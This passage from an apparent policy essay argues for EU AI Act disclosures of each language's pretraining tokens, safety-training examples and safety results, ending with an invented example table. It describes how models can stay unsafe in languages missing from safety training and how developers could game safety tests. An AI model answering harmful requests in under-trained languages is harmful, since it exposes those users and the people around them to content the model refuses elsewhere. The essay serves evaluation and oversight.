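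Broad bands would protect more of a developer's secrets but remove much of the detail. Suppose each band covered a tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 billion tokens. The earlier estimates for Apertus would put Arabic, Korean, Vietnamese, Thai, Hindi and Bengali in that band, and Swahili one or two bands lower. Tenfold bands would be hardly more precise than the web tiers, but they would still show when a developer had used far more or far less text in a language than its share of the web.

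### The languages of safety-training data

Knowing which languages a developer covered in safety training would help evaluators find languages that a model writes well but hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests in. According to the mismatch account, these languages are the most dangerous, and pretraining token counts alone can't identify them.

When Neuwinger and colleagues gave Apertus-8B safety examples in 44 languages, it became far safer in Yoruba, which they had included, than in Zulu, which they had left out. But it also improved greatly in most of the other omitted languages, so a language's absence from the safety data is a reason to test the model in that language but not enough to predict failure. The omission deserves most weight when the language also has little pretraining text, or when the developer used safety examples in only a few languages.

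Safety datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, so developers can easily count the examples in each language once they decide what to count, which is harder. When developers supply only the requests, as they may in reinforcement learning, they should report the languages of those requests and whether they checked the reward model in each. The refusals of the Apertus v1.5 base model suggest that some safety training may also happen during pretraining, which a disclosure limited to the final stage would omit.

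A developer could satisfy a weak version of this duty in an afternoon by machine-translating 100 requests into 100 languages. The audit of French, Swahili and Hausa datasets found a milder form of this problem: some collections presented translated material as native. A useful disclosure would have to give the number of examples per language, how many of them native speakers wrote or checked, and the types of harm they cover. Even then, a developer that used 5,000 good Hausa examples badly could improve safety less than one that used 500 well.

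The main objection to disclosing the breakdown by language is that it would show people who want to misuse a model which languages to try first. That is a fair concern for the most serious harms, but trying a request in 50 languages takes little effort, and researchers already publish which languages open models are weak in. Developers could give the breakdown for chemical and biological weapons only to the AI Office and approved evaluators, and publish the rest.

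### Safety results in each language

A developer's own safety results would be the most useful disclosure for deciding where to test next. Evaluators could use them without a theory of how training text affects behaviour. The results would also help a company choosing a model for customers who write in Greek or Turkish, since the company can't learn much from a token count.

Developers could produce these results cheaply. The screening procedure proposed earlier needs 14,750 answers to cover 59 languages, and a company that serves hundreds of millions of people can generate and label that many quickly. Having native speakers check answers costs more but is still affordable. Reading 200 answers in each of the EU's 24 official languages, at two minutes an answer, would take 160 hours. Small developers could start with fewer languages or share the cost of a common test.

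This is also the easiest of the four disclosures to manipulate. A developer can choose easy requests, train on the test, use a lenient judge model or leave out its worst languages. It can also run the test several times and publish only the best result. If a model's true unsafe-answer rate in a language is 10% and each test uses a fresh set of 200 requests, the best of five tests would show a rate of about 7.5% on average.

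To prevent this, an independent body could write the requests, keep them secret and change them regularly. Developers would run the test once for each release and report unsafe answers, refusals and unusable answers separately, along with refusals of harmless requests. They would also give the AI Office the answers themselves, so that native speakers could relabel a sample.

Outsiders can test any model they can access, but they can't examine its training data unless the developer discloses it. This is an argument for prioritizing disclosure of training data over test results, even though results are more useful to any one evaluator. But outsiders can usually start testing only after release, and few could repeat a 59-language test for every update, while a developer can have results ready on release day.

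### The trade-secret objection

Developers spend heavily on choosing and mixing their training data, and a rival could learn from the result. The Commission accepted this argument when it wrote the template, so it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law, and protected "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

Open Future replies that complete summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets because the big developers all train on much the same public data. That may be true of sources, but the argument is weaker for languages, because two companies can start from the same web pages and keep very different amounts of Korean. The amount they keep may reflect months of experiments. Open Future's reply also weakens the case for disclosing token counts, because if every developer used the same mix, evaluators could apply one open model's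 figures to all the others.

The four disclosures differ greatly in how much they would reveal to competitors. Many companies already advertise the languages they support, so a list of languages would reveal little. Safety results show how a model behaves, which a rival can already measure by using it. The languages of the safety examples reveal something about a company's priorities but little about how to build a better model. Only exact token counts expose the data mix. The AI Office could hold those counts and let approved researchers analyse them, while the public sees only ranges.

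Researchers can also already estimate parts of an undisclosed language mix from tokenizers and generated text, though not well enough for small languages. Rivals with large budgets can do this as well as anyone, so secrecy probably hinders independent evaluators more than it hinders competitors.

### What the AI Office could ask for

The Commission could add the first three disclosures by revising the template, which its notice allows. A list of languages would fit easily. The template already covers fine-tuning and alignment data, so a language field for safety examples would fit too. Token counts are more doubtful, because the Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", and developers would probably argue that a table of token counts is too technical. Reporting the counts in bands would be easier to defend than requiring exact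 figures.

Article 53(1)(d) doesn't cover safety results, because they aren't training content. The Act has separate risk-assessment duties for the most advanced models, and per-language testing seems to belong under those duties. That would leave out smaller models, including some of the open ones with the largest gaps.

Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions in the template and a central website for all the summaries. Both would help here, since a table is harder to fill with general phrases than a text box. This is what part of one might look like for an invented model:

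| Language | Distinct pretraining tokens | Safety examples | Written or checked by native speakers | Harmful requests: unsafe / refused / unusable | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1 trillion | 60,000 | 80% | 1% / 97% / 2% | 4% |
| Greek | 10–100 billion | 0 | – | not tested | not tested |
| Bengali | 10–100 billion | 8,000 | 5% | 6% / 85% / 9% | 12% |
| Zulu | under 1 billion | 0 | – | 4% / 10% / 86% | 1% |

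An evaluator with time for one language should probably start with Greek. The model was trained on enough Greek text to write the language well, but its developer supplied no Greek safety examples, and nobody has tested the model's safety in Greek. Bengali comes next, because native speakers have seen few of the Bengali safety examples and the model's rate of unsafe answers in Bengali is six times its rate in English.

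Zulu's unsafe-answer rate is 4%, lower than Bengali's, but 86% of the Zulu answers were unusable, so the low rate mostly reflects the model's poor Zulu. The evaluator, with only the token column, would have started with Zulu and had no reason to choose between Greek and Bengali.
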